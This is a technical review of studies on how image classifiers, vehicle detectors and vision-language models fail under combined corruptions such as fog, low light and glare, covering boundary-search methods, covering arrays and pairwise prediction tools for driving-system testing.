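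*CARBEN* compared how ten leading networks ranked under the pixel attack alone and under all six changes. The rank correlation was 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One network kept 66.10% accuracy under the pixel attack, far more than the leader's 41.92%, but only 4.88% under all six changes. Much of its loss came from the semantic attacks, which alone cut its accuracy to 17.37%. Testing the two networks on the pixel attack alone would therefore favor the one that does worse under all six changes.

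### Learning corruptions one at a time

In *CARBEN*, an attacker tailors the corruptions to the network. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (Mason, Sasaki and colleagues, 2023) instead uses six corruptions fixed in advance, each at a single severity: changed contrast, blur, random bright and dark pixels, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl. The researchers trained networks on clean images and on images with one corruption, then tested them on combinations absent from training. They tested 160 of the 1,950 possible ordered combinations of two or more corruptions, including all 30 ordered pairs, on handwritten characters, small photographs and faces.

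With only one corruption present, all the networks were nearly as accurate as a clean-trained network on clean images. Accuracy fell with each added corruption, although combinations should have caused almost no loss if their effects were independent. On pairs, the networks did worse than on single corruptions but still much better than guessing. With five or six corruptions, they rarely did better than guessing.

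One explanation is that some combinations, such as blur followed by heavy noise, may leave nothing that a network or a person could recognise. But a quarter turn and a colour inversion lose no information, and a person could easily undo both. Neither ordinary training nor the invariance training described below reached clean-level accuracy on any pair, so for reversible pairs like this one, the failure comes from what the networks had learned. These results are better evidence of harmful interaction than the attack results, because each corruption is the same whether it is applied alone or with another.

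Mason and colleagues compared three ways of training. The first mixes all the single-corruption images together. The second, invariance training, also teaches the network to represent an image the same way internally whichever corruption it carries. This brought only small gains on combinations, although many researchers expect it to help with unfamiliar conditions. Networks whose representations agreed more closely across single corruptions were not reliably more accurate on combinations.

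The third method worked best in nearly every comparison. The researchers trained a network on clean images, froze it, and then trained a separate module for each corruption. Each module sits between two layers of the network and converts the internal representation of a corrupted image, such as a blurred one, into that of the clean image. For an image that was both blurred and inverted, they applied the two modules in turn. Neither module had been trained on the combination, but each only had to undo its own corruption. A single network trained on all the corruptions together has no separate steps to reuse in this way.

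The modular method is far from usable in a car. Someone has to specify which corruptions are present, and training requires a clean copy of every corrupted image. Results also varied considerably when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start, mainly because the modules ended up in different layers. In one repeat, the modular network did substantially worse on faces. The main results come from one of three starts, which the researchers chose because it illustrated the findings most clearly. Mason and colleagues also tried separate networks that removed corruptions from the image itself, one after another. These did relatively poorly on images with two or three corruptions but often did best on images with more.

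Training a driving system's detector on fog, glare and blur separately probably gives some protection when two of them occur together, as the results on pairs suggest. It also raises the score on each single test, so the detector can look safe on every condition in its test plan and still lose accuracy on pairs. Engineers should be most careful about single-corruption scores when the same corruptions were used in training. The size of the loss does not carry over to driving, because the experiments used characters and faces rather than pedestrians, and included a swirl distortion that does not occur on roads.

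Hsiung and colleagues tested training on combinations of corruptions as a remedy, using CIFAR-10. A network trained only against pixel attacks had 8.1% accuracy when an attack applied five semantic changes in an order found by search. Further training on random mixtures of those changes raised this to 47.5%, while a network trained on mixtures chosen by the attack search reached 67.8%. The latter's accuracy on clean images was 83.4%, about one and a half points below that of the network trained on pixel attacks alone. It also had an advantage in the test, which used the same kind of attack as its training. The rise from 8.1% to 47.5% is more relevant to ordinary conditions, since the random mixtures needed no attacker.

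### The habit of testing one corruption at a time

Most benchmarks still leave combinations out. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covers corruptions similar to the glare, shadow and occlusion in the street example. The study digitally added physically plausible shadows, patches of light or obstructions to traffic signs, and tested specialised sign recognisers and general image classifiers on two collections of signs. Networks with a spatial transformer, a component that realigns the image before classification, were the most robust, particularly to the changes in light. The abstract compares the three corruptions as distinct attacks and mentions no test of a sign that is both shadowed and partly hidden, so the study is not evidence that recognition fails under the combination.

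Each of the 600 corrupted clips in Aher's dataset contains only one of the 12 degradations. Aher acknowledges that real degradations often coincide, such as rain with drops on the lens, or low light with motion blur. Researchers can create these combinations by running the published scripts with several corruptions switched on, but they would have to consider the order. Mason and colleagues point out that shrinking an object in an image and then blurring it imitates a sharp, distant object seen through blurred vision, while blurring it first imitates an object that is itself blurred. Similarly, the script should add rain before drops on the lens, because the rain is part of the scene being viewed through the lens. The clips also have no bounding boxes around pedestrians or cars, so researchers must label these objects before counting how many are missed.

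Studies tend to test corruptions one at a time, partly because combining them requires many more test clips. Applying twelve corruptions separately, at five severity levels each, turns ten clips into 600. The same twelve corruptions form 66 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, so testing every pair would turn ten clips into 16,500. Varying the order or adding a third corruption would increase the number further.

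Severity levels may not be comparable across corruptions, which makes joint tests harder to interpret. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) gathered 59 degradation programs from three research traditions and applied them one at a time to 5,000 photographs to test object detectors. Two programs were called "Gaussian blur" and had levels from 1 to 5, but the same level meant a different amount of blur in each. Even within one program, the steps between levels were uneven when measured by how much each image differed from the original. A joint test at "level 3 fog and level 3 blur" could therefore pair a mild corruption with a severe one, and the severe one might be to blame if the detector failed.

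Mammen and colleagues applied the one-at-a-time design to vision-language models, which answer written questions about a driving scene. Following an earlier benchmark with 20 perturbations, they gave five such models images with glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens. On questions about objects, counts and directions, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 42.1% to 29.5% in glare but only to 40.6% in fog. If glare and fog acted independently, accuracy under both would be about 28.4%, barely worse than under glare alone. Nobody tested the two together, and the true figure could be lower or slightly higher.

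Testing the pair together would not always be informative, either. On questions taken from French driving theory tests, the same model scored 55.8% on clean images and between 53.8% and 56.4% under the four corruptions. Mammen and colleagues note earlier findings that such models rely heavily on language when the image is poor, and the multiple-choice answers may give them enough information to respond. A model that can answer without a clear view of the road may also keep its score under two corruptions, which would not show that it could still detect a pedestrian.

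## Where vehicle detectors fail under combined weather

Whether two conditions cause a compound failure depends on the severity of each, so testing at only one severity can easily miss the failure. In November 2026, Li and colleagues varied fog, low light, rain, snowfall and snow on the ground in small steps and scored three vehicle detectors on thousands of combinations. They were mainly interested in ALONSO, a method that searches for the boundary between passing and failing weather with few tests. To check the method, they measured every combination in their design, including the clean and single-condition runs needed to identify a compound failure.

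### One set of roads, 4,201 weather settings

The scenes are the 7,481 labelled training images of KITTI. *CD-Buffer* (2026), a study of adapting detectors to bad weather, notes that these images show clean daytime driving. Software estimates the depth of each scene, then edits the image, adding ground snow and wetness first, then darkness, then fog, and finally falling rain or snow. Each control has nine levels from 0 to 1. Raising the rain level keeps the existing drops and adds more from a fixed pool. The vehicles and their labels never change.

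*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2019) gives visibility in fog as 2.996 divided by the fog's density k, so fog level 0.25 means visibility of about 200 metres and level 1 about 50 metres. Low light has no such simple conversion, so "full" low light means only the darkest edit.

The design never combines rain with snowfall, which leaves nine pairs and seven triples of conditions. The 4,201 distinct settings comprise 1 clear setting, 5 × 8 with one condition, 9 × 8² with two and 7 × 8³ with three. Each detector processes all 7,481 images at every setting and receives one F1 score for the whole set, so fully testing three detectors meant processing about 94 million images. The score covers cars, vans and trucks at least 25 pixels tall, but not pedestrians.

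### Each detector has its own boundary

Li and colleagues used three off-the-shelf detectors. YOLO11s is small and fast and processes the image in a single pass. Faster R-CNN, an older design, first proposes regions and then classifies them. RT-DETR-L uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. All three had to reach an F1 score of 0.65.

| Detector | Clean F1 | F1 at fog 0.5 and full low light | Settings that meet 0.65 |
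|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 of 4,201 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 of 4,201 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 of 4,201 |

YOLO11s has the best clean score, but it is the only detector that fails in darkness and fog with 100 metres of visibility. Its score drops by 0.139, more than four times RT-DETR-L's drop of 0.032.

Such reversals are rare, however. YOLO11s fails while Faster R-CNN passes at only 28 of the 4,201 settings, and the opposite happens at 769. The three detectors do not all agree at 2,626 settings (62.51%), but at 1,829 of these only RT-DETR-L differs from the other two. Much of this disagreement arises because RT-DETR-L starts only 0.049 above the requirement, so it fails in much of the weather that the other two withstand.

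Even so, one detector's results are a poor guide to another's. When Li and colleagues used the boundary they had fitted for one detector to predict whether another would pass at settings between the grid points, the error rate rose from 0.95% to 34.50%. Their shared map of the weather, with a correction for each detector's general level, had an error rate of 12.32% with the same number of tests and 5.22% with three times as many. The correction is the same in all weather, so it cannot represent a detector that handles fog better than another but darkness worse.

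Rankings also depend on whether a study measures how much performance a detector loses or how much it has left. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles*, increased seven weather and lighting effects one at a time, in steps of 2.5%, until each detector's main detection changed. Faster R-CNN lasted to 71.9% of full strength on average and YOLOv11s to 43.5%, which appears to reverse the ranking from Li and colleagues' pass counts. But Pettersen and Zhu compared each detector with its own output on the clean image, whereas Li and colleagues required every detector to meet the same fixed score.

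Both patterns appear in real photographs. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* scores detectors by mean average precision, which combines results over many confidence thresholds. Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather score on average across fog, rain, snow and night, and a larger YOLO11 model kept 75%. The YOLO11 model still scored higher in bad weather, at 0.51 against 0.45. For an engineer who needs a minimum level of performance, the bad-weather scores matter more than the percentages kept.

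The confidence threshold affects the boundary too. Li and colleagues used the same threshold for every detector in every weather condition, keeping boxes that scored at least 0.25. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a threshold on clear days so that a detector would miss at most 20% of objects. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold enough to get back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

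A confidence score of 0.25 also means different things in different detectors. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* measured the average gap between confidence and the share of boxes that were correct. The gap stayed below 0.03 for the YOLO models, but was 0.20 to 0.28 for Faster R-CNN and 0.44 to 0.58 for DETR, a relative of RT-DETR-L. Some of the disagreement between detectors may therefore come from the shared threshold, and separate thresholds might reduce it.

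### Counting the failures that need two conditions

Each grid in Li and colleagues' results covers one detector under one set of conditions, and a grid crosses the requirement if it contains both passing and failing settings. Across the three detectors, 5 of the 15 one-condition grids cross, as do 19 of the 27 two-condition grids and 19 of the 21 three-condition grids. In all the others, the detector passes throughout. These totals are enough to prove that at least one compound failure occurred. Li and colleagues do not state this result, but it can be inferred from their published numbers, as shown below.

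If fog alone makes a detector fail, every pair that includes fog must also cross the requirement for that detector, because the pair's grid includes the fog-only settings. Such a crossing is not evidence of a joint effect. The five one-condition crossings can explain only some of the 19 two-condition crossings in this way.

Fog, low light and ground snow each appear in four pairs. Rain and snowfall never occur together, so they appear in three each. For any one detector, one crossing condition can therefore explain at most four pairs, two can explain at most seven because the pair containing both counts only once, and three can explain all nine. The totals do not show how the five crossings divide among the three detectors, so the table covers every possible division.

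| Crossing conditions per detector | Most two-condition crossings they can explain |
|---|---|
| 2, 2 and 1 | 7 + 7 + 4 = 18 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 9 + 4 + 4 = 17 |
| 3, 2 and 0 | 9 + 7 + 0 = 16 |
| 4, 1 and 0 | 9 + 4 + 0 = 13 |
| 5, 0 and 0 | 9 + 0 + 0 = 9 |

They can account for at most 18 of the 19 grids that cross. So in at least one grid, the detector passes at every tested level of each condition alone but fails at some combination of the two. All three detectors also pass in clear weather, so this is a compound failure by the strict definition.

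The true number of compound failures is probably higher. A detector that fails in full fog may withstand half-strength fog and some darkness separately but fail when they are combined. That would be a compound failure, but the whole grid is counted as a fog failure. However, the totals do not identify the pair of conditions or the detector, and the score may have fallen only just below 0.65. They also do not show whether the two conditions interacted or their separate losses simply added up to more than the detector's margin. RT-DETR-L has so little margin that two small losses could easily use it up.

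The same method finds no failure that needs three conditions. If a detector fails under fog with low light, rain with ground snow, and snowfall with ground snow, all seven of its three-condition grids must also cross. The 19 two-condition crossings are more than enough to explain the 19 three-condition crossings.

### One frame that fails only under both

Li and colleagues also give an example from three consecutive frames of one KITTI drive. On frame 6, YOLO11s meets the requirement in clear weather, with fog alone at 0.25, and with low light alone at 0.25. With both, it fails because it finds only one of four vehicles, with no false boxes, for an F1 of 0.40. On frames 5 and 7, it finds two of the four under the same combination, for an F1 of 0.67, which passes.

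This is a compound failure in mild conditions, but a very small one. The frame contains only four vehicles, and it passes if the detector finds two but fails if it finds one. Each vehicle missed under the combination may also have been missed in fog or low light alone. Suppose YOLO11s found vehicles A and B in fog, B and C in low light, and only B when the two were combined. The frame would fail only under the combination, even though low light alone would have hidden A and fog alone would have hidden C. Only a list of the vehicles found in each run could rule this out.

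Even in clear weather, the detectors switched between pass and fail from one frame to the next in 11.1% of cases. The rate was 16.9% in fog at 0.5 and 16.7% with fog and low light both at 0.25. A tracker might well compensate for a one-frame failure, but the study scores each frame separately and includes no tracker.

### How the search works

Testing all 729 settings of a three-condition grid takes a lot of computing time, and random testing needs many runs when failures are rare. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010) developed the approach that ALONSO adapts. In *Sequential design of computer experiments*, they give an example from engineering simulation in which estimating a failure probability of 0.2% with a standard error of a tenth of that value takes about 50,000 random runs, or 35 days at one minute per run.

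Their alternative is to fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the results so far and use it to choose the next test. In the model, F1 scores at different settings are correlated, more strongly the closer the settings are. The model gives a predicted F1 for each untested setting, along with a standard deviation that is larger where there are no tests nearby. In ALONSO the correlation fades over a distance of 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale. In the usual form of the model, two scores one level apart would then have a correlation of about 0.87 before any tests, and two scores four levels apart about 0.11.

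The prediction and its standard deviation give a probability p that the detector meets the requirement at that setting. ALONSO measures the uncertainty of each pass-or-fail answer as

p × (1 − p),

which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and close to zero when the answer is almost certain. It adds this up over all untested settings. Then it draws up a shortlist of at most 16, made up of the eight settings closest to the requirement relative to their standard deviation and the eight with the largest standard deviations, and tests the one that should reduce the total most. It plans only one test ahead. Working out the best complete sequence becomes impractical after a few steps, as Bect and colleagues explain.

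In one run testing YOLO11s under fog and low light, ALONSO's model used seven results to predict an F1 of 0.658 at fog 0.5 and low light 0.875, with a standard deviation of 0.078. This gave a pass probability of 0.54. A test at that setting was expected to remove about 0.25 of uncertainty there and 1.28 across the other 73 untested settings, more than any other setting on the shortlist. The measured F1 was 0.643, which was a fail. Seven tests later, ALONSO chose fog 0.375 at the same low light level and measured an F1 of 0.668, which was a pass. If F1 falls linearly between these two points, the boundary lies at fog 0.465, or a visibility of about 107 metres.

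ALONSO stops once the untested settings whose 90% interval for F1 includes 0.65 make up at most 10% of the grid three times in a row. On the three-condition grids where F1 crosses the requirement, it needed an average of 69.28 tests out of 729. Li and colleagues ran the search from ten starting points on each of the 19 grids. In 188 of the 190 runs, ALONSO stayed within their error limits, classifying at most 5% of failing settings as passes and at most 5% of passing settings as failures.

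The two runs that stopped too early both involved Faster R-CNN, which failed at only 6 of the 729 settings in one run and 13 in the other. Each time, the search missed one of these failures. Even one missed setting can matter, because a compound failure may occur at only a few settings, where several conditions are strong at once. A rule that allows 72 undecided settings can stop the search while those few are still undecided.

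Other methods that test near the boundary need almost as few tests as ALONSO. One called expected feasibility reached Li and colleagues' accuracy target after 68.87 tests on average, compared with ALONSO's 67.50. Its stopping decisions were less reliable, since it met both error limits in only 174 of the 190 runs. Random selection, using the same Gaussian process, reached the target within 128 tests in 58 runs. The roughly tenfold reduction in tests from the full grid therefore comes more from testing near the boundary than from ALONSO's particular rule for choosing those tests.

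### Predicting the boundary for another view

A boundary averaged over thousands of scenes may not be accurate for a given scene. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict, from a clear image of a scene, the F1 scores for all 729 combinations of fog, low light and rain. They combined its predictions with scores already measured on similar-looking frames from the same drive.

On 6,676 held-out frames, this method correctly predicted whether the detector would pass or fail at 77.76% of weather settings. Using the drive's average response for every frame gave 66.00%. Accuracy rose to 81.95% after four tests on each new frame, one in clear weather and three in combined conditions. The method still wrongly predicted a pass at 16% of the settings where the detector failed, down from 22% before the tests.

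These results come from familiar roads, since each new frame belonged to one of 40 drives that also supplied training frames, often with nearly the same view. Li and colleagues checked how much this helped by copying the scores of the most similar frame. The copied answers were wrong 24.12% of the time when frames were held out at random, but 38.72% of the time when a continuous stretch of the drive was held out, slightly worse than the drive average at 37.80%. This check covers only the copying step, but it makes success on an entirely new route doubtful, and Li and colleagues did not test one. A car also couldn't run the four tests on the road, because they use F1, which can't be calculated until someone labels the vehicles in the new frame.

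### Edited weather and real weather

The greatest uncertainty is whether the measured boundaries hold in real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of many networks on edited images and on real photographs. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between edited brightness and real night. A detector's result in edited fog and darkness, the pair in most of Li and colleagues' examples, may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on a real foggy night. The correlations are a reason for caution but don't estimate the size of the error, because Li and colleagues' fog follows the depth of the scene and the networks Agnihotri and colleagues tested label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

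Estimating depth from a single photograph also introduces errors. Hahner and colleagues point out that imperfect depth leaves visible artefacts in simulated fog. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, detectors trained only on synthetic fog did not convincingly outperform clear-weather detectors in real fog. Snow edits can also change the content of the scene. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) found that this had happened in 28% of failed snow edits, compared with 10% of failed fog edits. That study covered other editing tools, but the problem would matter here because Li and colleagues keep the original labels after every edit.

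Keeping the labels also means that a vehicle completely hidden by fog counts as a miss. In full-strength fog, only 0.25% of the light from an object 100 metres away reaches the camera. Some of the failing settings may therefore be too hard for any camera-based detector, and the remedy would be another sensor or a lower speed.

The five controls don't include glare, shadow or a parked van. Pettersen and Zhu tested sun flare and shadow, but only separately. On average, YOLOv11s first changed its output at 53% of full flare and at 20% of full shadow. Their tests don't show what happens when flare and shadow below those levels coincide. Pettersen and Zhu also warn that such percentages need calibrating against real measurements before being used as safety limits.

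Researchers could use recordings from real roads to check a predicted boundary. *CATS-V2V* (2025) contains drives by two instrumented cars at ten locations, in conditions that include rain, snow, direct sunlight and night. The boundary could be compared with a detector's results at the same place on different days. However, the other traffic would have changed between visits, so a vehicle missed in snow at night might have been harder to see than the ones on the clear drive even in the same conditions.

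## Estimating combinations from fewer tests

The number of possible tests grows quickly with each added perturbation. Three perturbations at six severity levels, including zero, make 216 combinations, or 916 if their order matters. A fourth perturbation raises these counts to 1,296 and 18,321. Each test runs the model on a whole set of images, so 216 tests on 10,000 images take 2.16 million runs.

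ALONSO reduces the number of tests by using the results so far to choose the next one. Engineers can also plan a short list of tests in which every pair of conditions appears at least once, or test each pair separately and use the results to predict the effects of larger combinations.

### Every pair in nine tests

A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once. With t = 2, it covers all pairs. Four factors with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine tests are enough to cover every pair (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021, *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*). The array below does this for four perturbations, where 0 means no perturbation, 1 means mild and 2 means strong.

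| Test | Glare | Shadow | Occlusion | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain each of the nine combinations of their values exactly once. This is possible because each test covers six pairs of factors, so nine tests cover all 54 pairs of values.

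A set of tests can also cover only some of the pairs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines t-way coverage as the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in the set. The first three tests above contain 18 of the 54 pairs, so their pairwise coverage is 33%. All nine tests cover 100% of pairs but only 33% of triples (36 of 108). For example, no test combines strong glare, strong shadow and strong occlusion, so the tests would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are strong.

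Planned tests cover pairs of values more efficiently than random ones. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues used ten properties, such as time of day, fog and shadow, to describe a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car. A covering array needed 21 tests to include all 321 possible pairs. Sets of 21 random tests typically missed about 28 pairs, and sets of 50 still missed about three.

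Covering arrays are less useful for showing that a failure is compound. Apart from the clean test, every test in the table applies three perturbations. If a detector fails test 8, the cause could be strong glare alone, strong fog alone, or any pair among glare, shadow and fog. Identifying the cause takes six more runs, one for each perturbation and one for each pair.

### The few-factors assumption

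Covering arrays rely on the assumption that most failures need only a few conditions, and the evidence for this comes from conventional software. Kuhn and colleagues report that, of the 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to count the conditions, 97% involved flaws that pairwise testing could detect, and the most complex needed four conditions. More than 70% of the documented failures in a web browser and a server needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Pairwise testing was less effective on software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, where it exposed over 80% of two kinds of planning flaw but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

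Kuhn works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but adds that even this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

The rule suits ordinary software because programmers write conditions into the code. In one of NIST's examples, a fault occurs when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2, so a test with both values can expose it. In discussing autonomous systems, NIST notes that a neural network's behaviour depends on connections formed from large amounts of data. Four or five mild perturbations might each slightly lower the confidence score for a pedestrian, but push it below the threshold only when combined. One perturbation can also mask the effect of others, as when darkening offsets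 glare, so a test may include a harmful pair and still pass.

Failures on the road may also depend on more than two factors. NIST (2023) lists three in the Hyundai competition accident that Tian and colleagues cite: rain, the car's angle and the direction of the sun. A news report is not enough to establish that all three were necessary, but if they were, a pairwise array might not have exposed the problem.

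Cody and colleagues add that a network's faults may not recur, so testing each combination once may not be enough. Testers must also divide continuous conditions such as fog density into levels, and the tests can miss a failure that occurs between two levels.

Whether coverage predicts a network's errors depends on which factors testers choose. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing each image by four simple factors. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network was right on 49% of images whose pairs of factor values had all appeared in training, but on only 18% of images with a new pair. One of the four factors came from a second network that grouped similar images, and without that factor the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error. An array of glare, shadow and fog levels could also reach full coverage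 and still leave out the factor that most affects the detector, such as the pedestrian's distance.

### Pairwise tests of steering networks

Chandrasekaran and colleagues applied pairwise arrays to three steering networks from the Udacity contest, including two that Tian and colleagues had tested with DeepTest. They first applied 70 changes, one at a time, to each of 19 photographs covering different steering angles. There were seven kinds of change, including blur, brightness and rotation, each at ten settings. For each photograph, they kept only the changes that moved every network's steering angle by 2.5 degrees or less. This left 16 to 50 changes, which they combined in a pairwise array, usually of about 120 tests.

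On one photograph, 29 of 121 combinations changed the steering of a network called Autumn by more than the permitted amount, and 95 did so for a second network, Chauffeur. The third network, Rambo, was steadier. With the limit at 2.5 degrees, it passed every combination on eight of the 19 photographs.

These failures meet the strict definition of a compound failure if the requirement is to stay within 2.5 degrees of the steering angle for the original photograph. Each change had passed alone at the same strength, whereas Tian and colleagues did not report whether this was true of the changes in DeepTest's chains. But a test could apply up to seven changes, each of which might move the steering by as much as 2.5 degrees, so many of the failures may only show that individually acceptable errors added up to more than 2.5 degrees. The tests also do not identify which changes were responsible,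 and a photograph that has been both rotated and shifted may require a different steering angle.

This work is now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were contest entries that output only a steering angle. A follow-up, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2021), compared the method with DeepTest only by how many of a network's units the images activated, and left the comparison with random testing to future work. But covering arrays are still in use. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) builds vehicle safety tests from arrays that cover all pairs or triples of influential factors.

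### Predicting triples from pairs

TestifAI, the tool developed by Arif and colleagues, tests all perturbations singly and in pairs, then predicts the results for larger combinations. With three perturbations at six levels, it runs 91 of the 216 tests: one clean, 15 with a single perturbation and 75 with a pair. It predicts the remaining 125, which combine all three. It also saves time by processing images in batches of 100 and ending a test early once successive accuracy estimates differ by less than 0.005.

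The tool then trains a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of 100 decision trees, on the severities used and whether the tested model was right on each image. Each tree sorts the results into groups by questions such as "is blur above level 2?" and predicts a combination's accuracy as the share of correct answers in its group. Users can ask for the predicted accuracy of a single combination or the average over a region, such as all combinations with every perturbation at level 3 or above.

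Arif and colleagues checked the predictions against complete sets of tests on five tasks, two of them related to driving. In one, a YOLOv11 detector processed 1,000 city driving images that were shifted, enlarged or changed in contrast. In the other, a network recognised German traffic signs in 12,630 images with darkening, video-coding errors or blur. The four-perturbation tests added brightness for the detector and overexposure for the sign images. None of these tests included occlusion, rain or fog.

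The predictions for three and four perturbations had an aggregate error below 7%. With three perturbations, the error was larger in the most severe region, where all three were at level 3 or above. The predicted average across the 27 untested combinations in this region was off by up to 10.9 percentage points. Individual combinations could be off by more, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

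The evaluation overstates accuracy on individual tests because it includes tests used for training. More than 90% of the errors across all 216 tests were within 0.1, but the forest was trained on 91 of those tests. If all the larger errors fell on the 125 triples it was not trained on, as many as 21 of them, or about one in six, could be off by more than 0.1.

The direction of the error matters for safety, but Arif and colleagues describe it inconsistently. They define the error as predicted accuracy minus true accuracy, so a positive error means the prediction is too optimistic, but their text calls positive errors pessimistic. Suppose TestifAI predicts 0.70 for a severe combination and the requirement is 0.65. If the prediction is 0.109 too high, the true accuracy is 0.591 and the model fails where an engineer expected it to pass. If the prediction is too low by the same amount, the worst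 outcome is probably an unnecessary test or an overly strict operating limit.

The forest's predictions may be too high in severe conditions. Each decision tree predicts by averaging results from training, so the forest can never predict an accuracy below the lowest one measured there. If the worst pair scored 40% and a triple would score 25%, the prediction for the triple would be at least 15 points too high. Accuracy generally fell as Arif and colleagues added perturbations, so predictions close to the lowest measured score call for the most caution.

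Skipping the triples saves 58% of the model runs. Ending tests early raised the saving to between about 62% and 83% on four of the five tasks and made no difference on the fifth. The potential saving grows with the number of perturbations. With four perturbations, the clean test, singles and pairs make up only 171 of the 1,296 tests.

Pairs contain a lot of information about larger combinations. Arif and colleagues found that the forest's predictions were worse when they trained it on the same number of randomly chosen tests instead of on pairs. They acknowledge that the method may be wrong when three perturbations together have an effect that doesn't appear in any pair. If engineers suspect such an effect, they recommend running a modest number of triples. Triples with predicted scores near the requirement would be sensible choices, along with some of the most severe triples.

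### Failures that a passing test set leaves behind

An average can look good even if many inputs are vulnerable to some combination of perturbations. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured this for visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. The study does not involve driving, and every joint test combines a degraded image with a question containing errors such as typos.

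Wan and Wang tested models on 1,500 questions, using five kinds of image degradation and five kinds of text change, each at four strengths. Each question had one clean test, 40 tests with a single change and 400 joint tests. Qwen2.5-VL passed the clean test and all the single-change tests on 540 questions. It failed 0.5% of the joint tests on those questions, but the failures were spread across 155 questions, or 29%. For a newer model, Qwen3-VL, 26% of the questions that passed the clean and single-change tests had at least one joint failure. These are compound failures by the strict definition, because each joint test used the same altered image and text as the single-change tests.

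Testing only the strongest combinations missed some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 joint tests at maximum strength, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL still failed some other combination. A model can pass a stronger test and fail a weaker one because Wan and Wang generated each level separately. The typing errors could fall in different places, and a picture could be brighter at one level and darker at the next. Li and colleagues' rain levels, by contrast, build on one another. On a road, a faint shadow across a pedestrian's legs may disrupt perception more than a dark shadow beside her.

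Pairwise arrays did worse than testing the strongest combinations first. The table shows the share of the affected questions that each approach found in 25 joint tests.

| Choice of joint tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise array, average of 64 | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest combinations first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke three other models | 80% | 80% |

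The arrays spread their tests evenly over mild and strong changes, whereas strong combinations caused more of the failures. Results from other models were the best guide, even though Li and colleagues found that one detector's boundary predicts another's poorly. This is possible because a ranking of the riskiest combinations only has to put the right tests near the top, without correctly predicting whether a model will pass or fail at every setting. A company replacing its detector could therefore begin with the combinations that most often made earlier detectors fail, if it has kept the results.

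Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, and about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable tests that had passed failed when rerun. They also reviewed 71 of the most doubtful failures by hand and confirmed 57. Random variation and grading mistakes explain some of the failures but not most of them. These percentages do not carry over to pedestrian detection, but a detector could also have a low overall failure rate and many scenes in which some combination of perturbations makes it fail.

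### Combinations that cannot or should not occur

Software can apply any set of perturbations to an image, including sets that could never occur on a road. Engineers can begin with the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system must work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every situation in that range, so tests should at least cover the essential ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) adds that a critical test must be possible for the vehicle to handle.

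Logical rules can exclude some combinations. The ten properties in Gladisch and colleagues' scene have 11,520 combinations. As an illustration, they added a rule that a wet or icy road always produces reflections, which reduced the total to 9,216. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for measuring the coverage of driving simulations, counts only admissible categories, so impossible ones do not lower the score.

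Deleting impossible tests from a finished array does not work, because each test also covers other pairs. Suppose an engineer decides that strong glare and strong fog cannot occur together. Deleting test 8 from the nine-test array would remove that pair but also five legitimate ones, including strong glare with mild shadow. Two new tests can restore them, one with only strong glare and mild shadow and the other with only mild shadow and strong fog. Excluding the combination therefore increases the array from nine tests to ten.

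Chandrasekaran and colleagues judged whether a change was plausible by the networks' own output, treating it as valid only if it barely affected the steering. This is a good way to select perturbations for a compound-failure test, but a poor measure of realism. A natural shadow that by itself confuses the network would be classed as invalid, and several individually valid changes could together produce an image that no camera would record.

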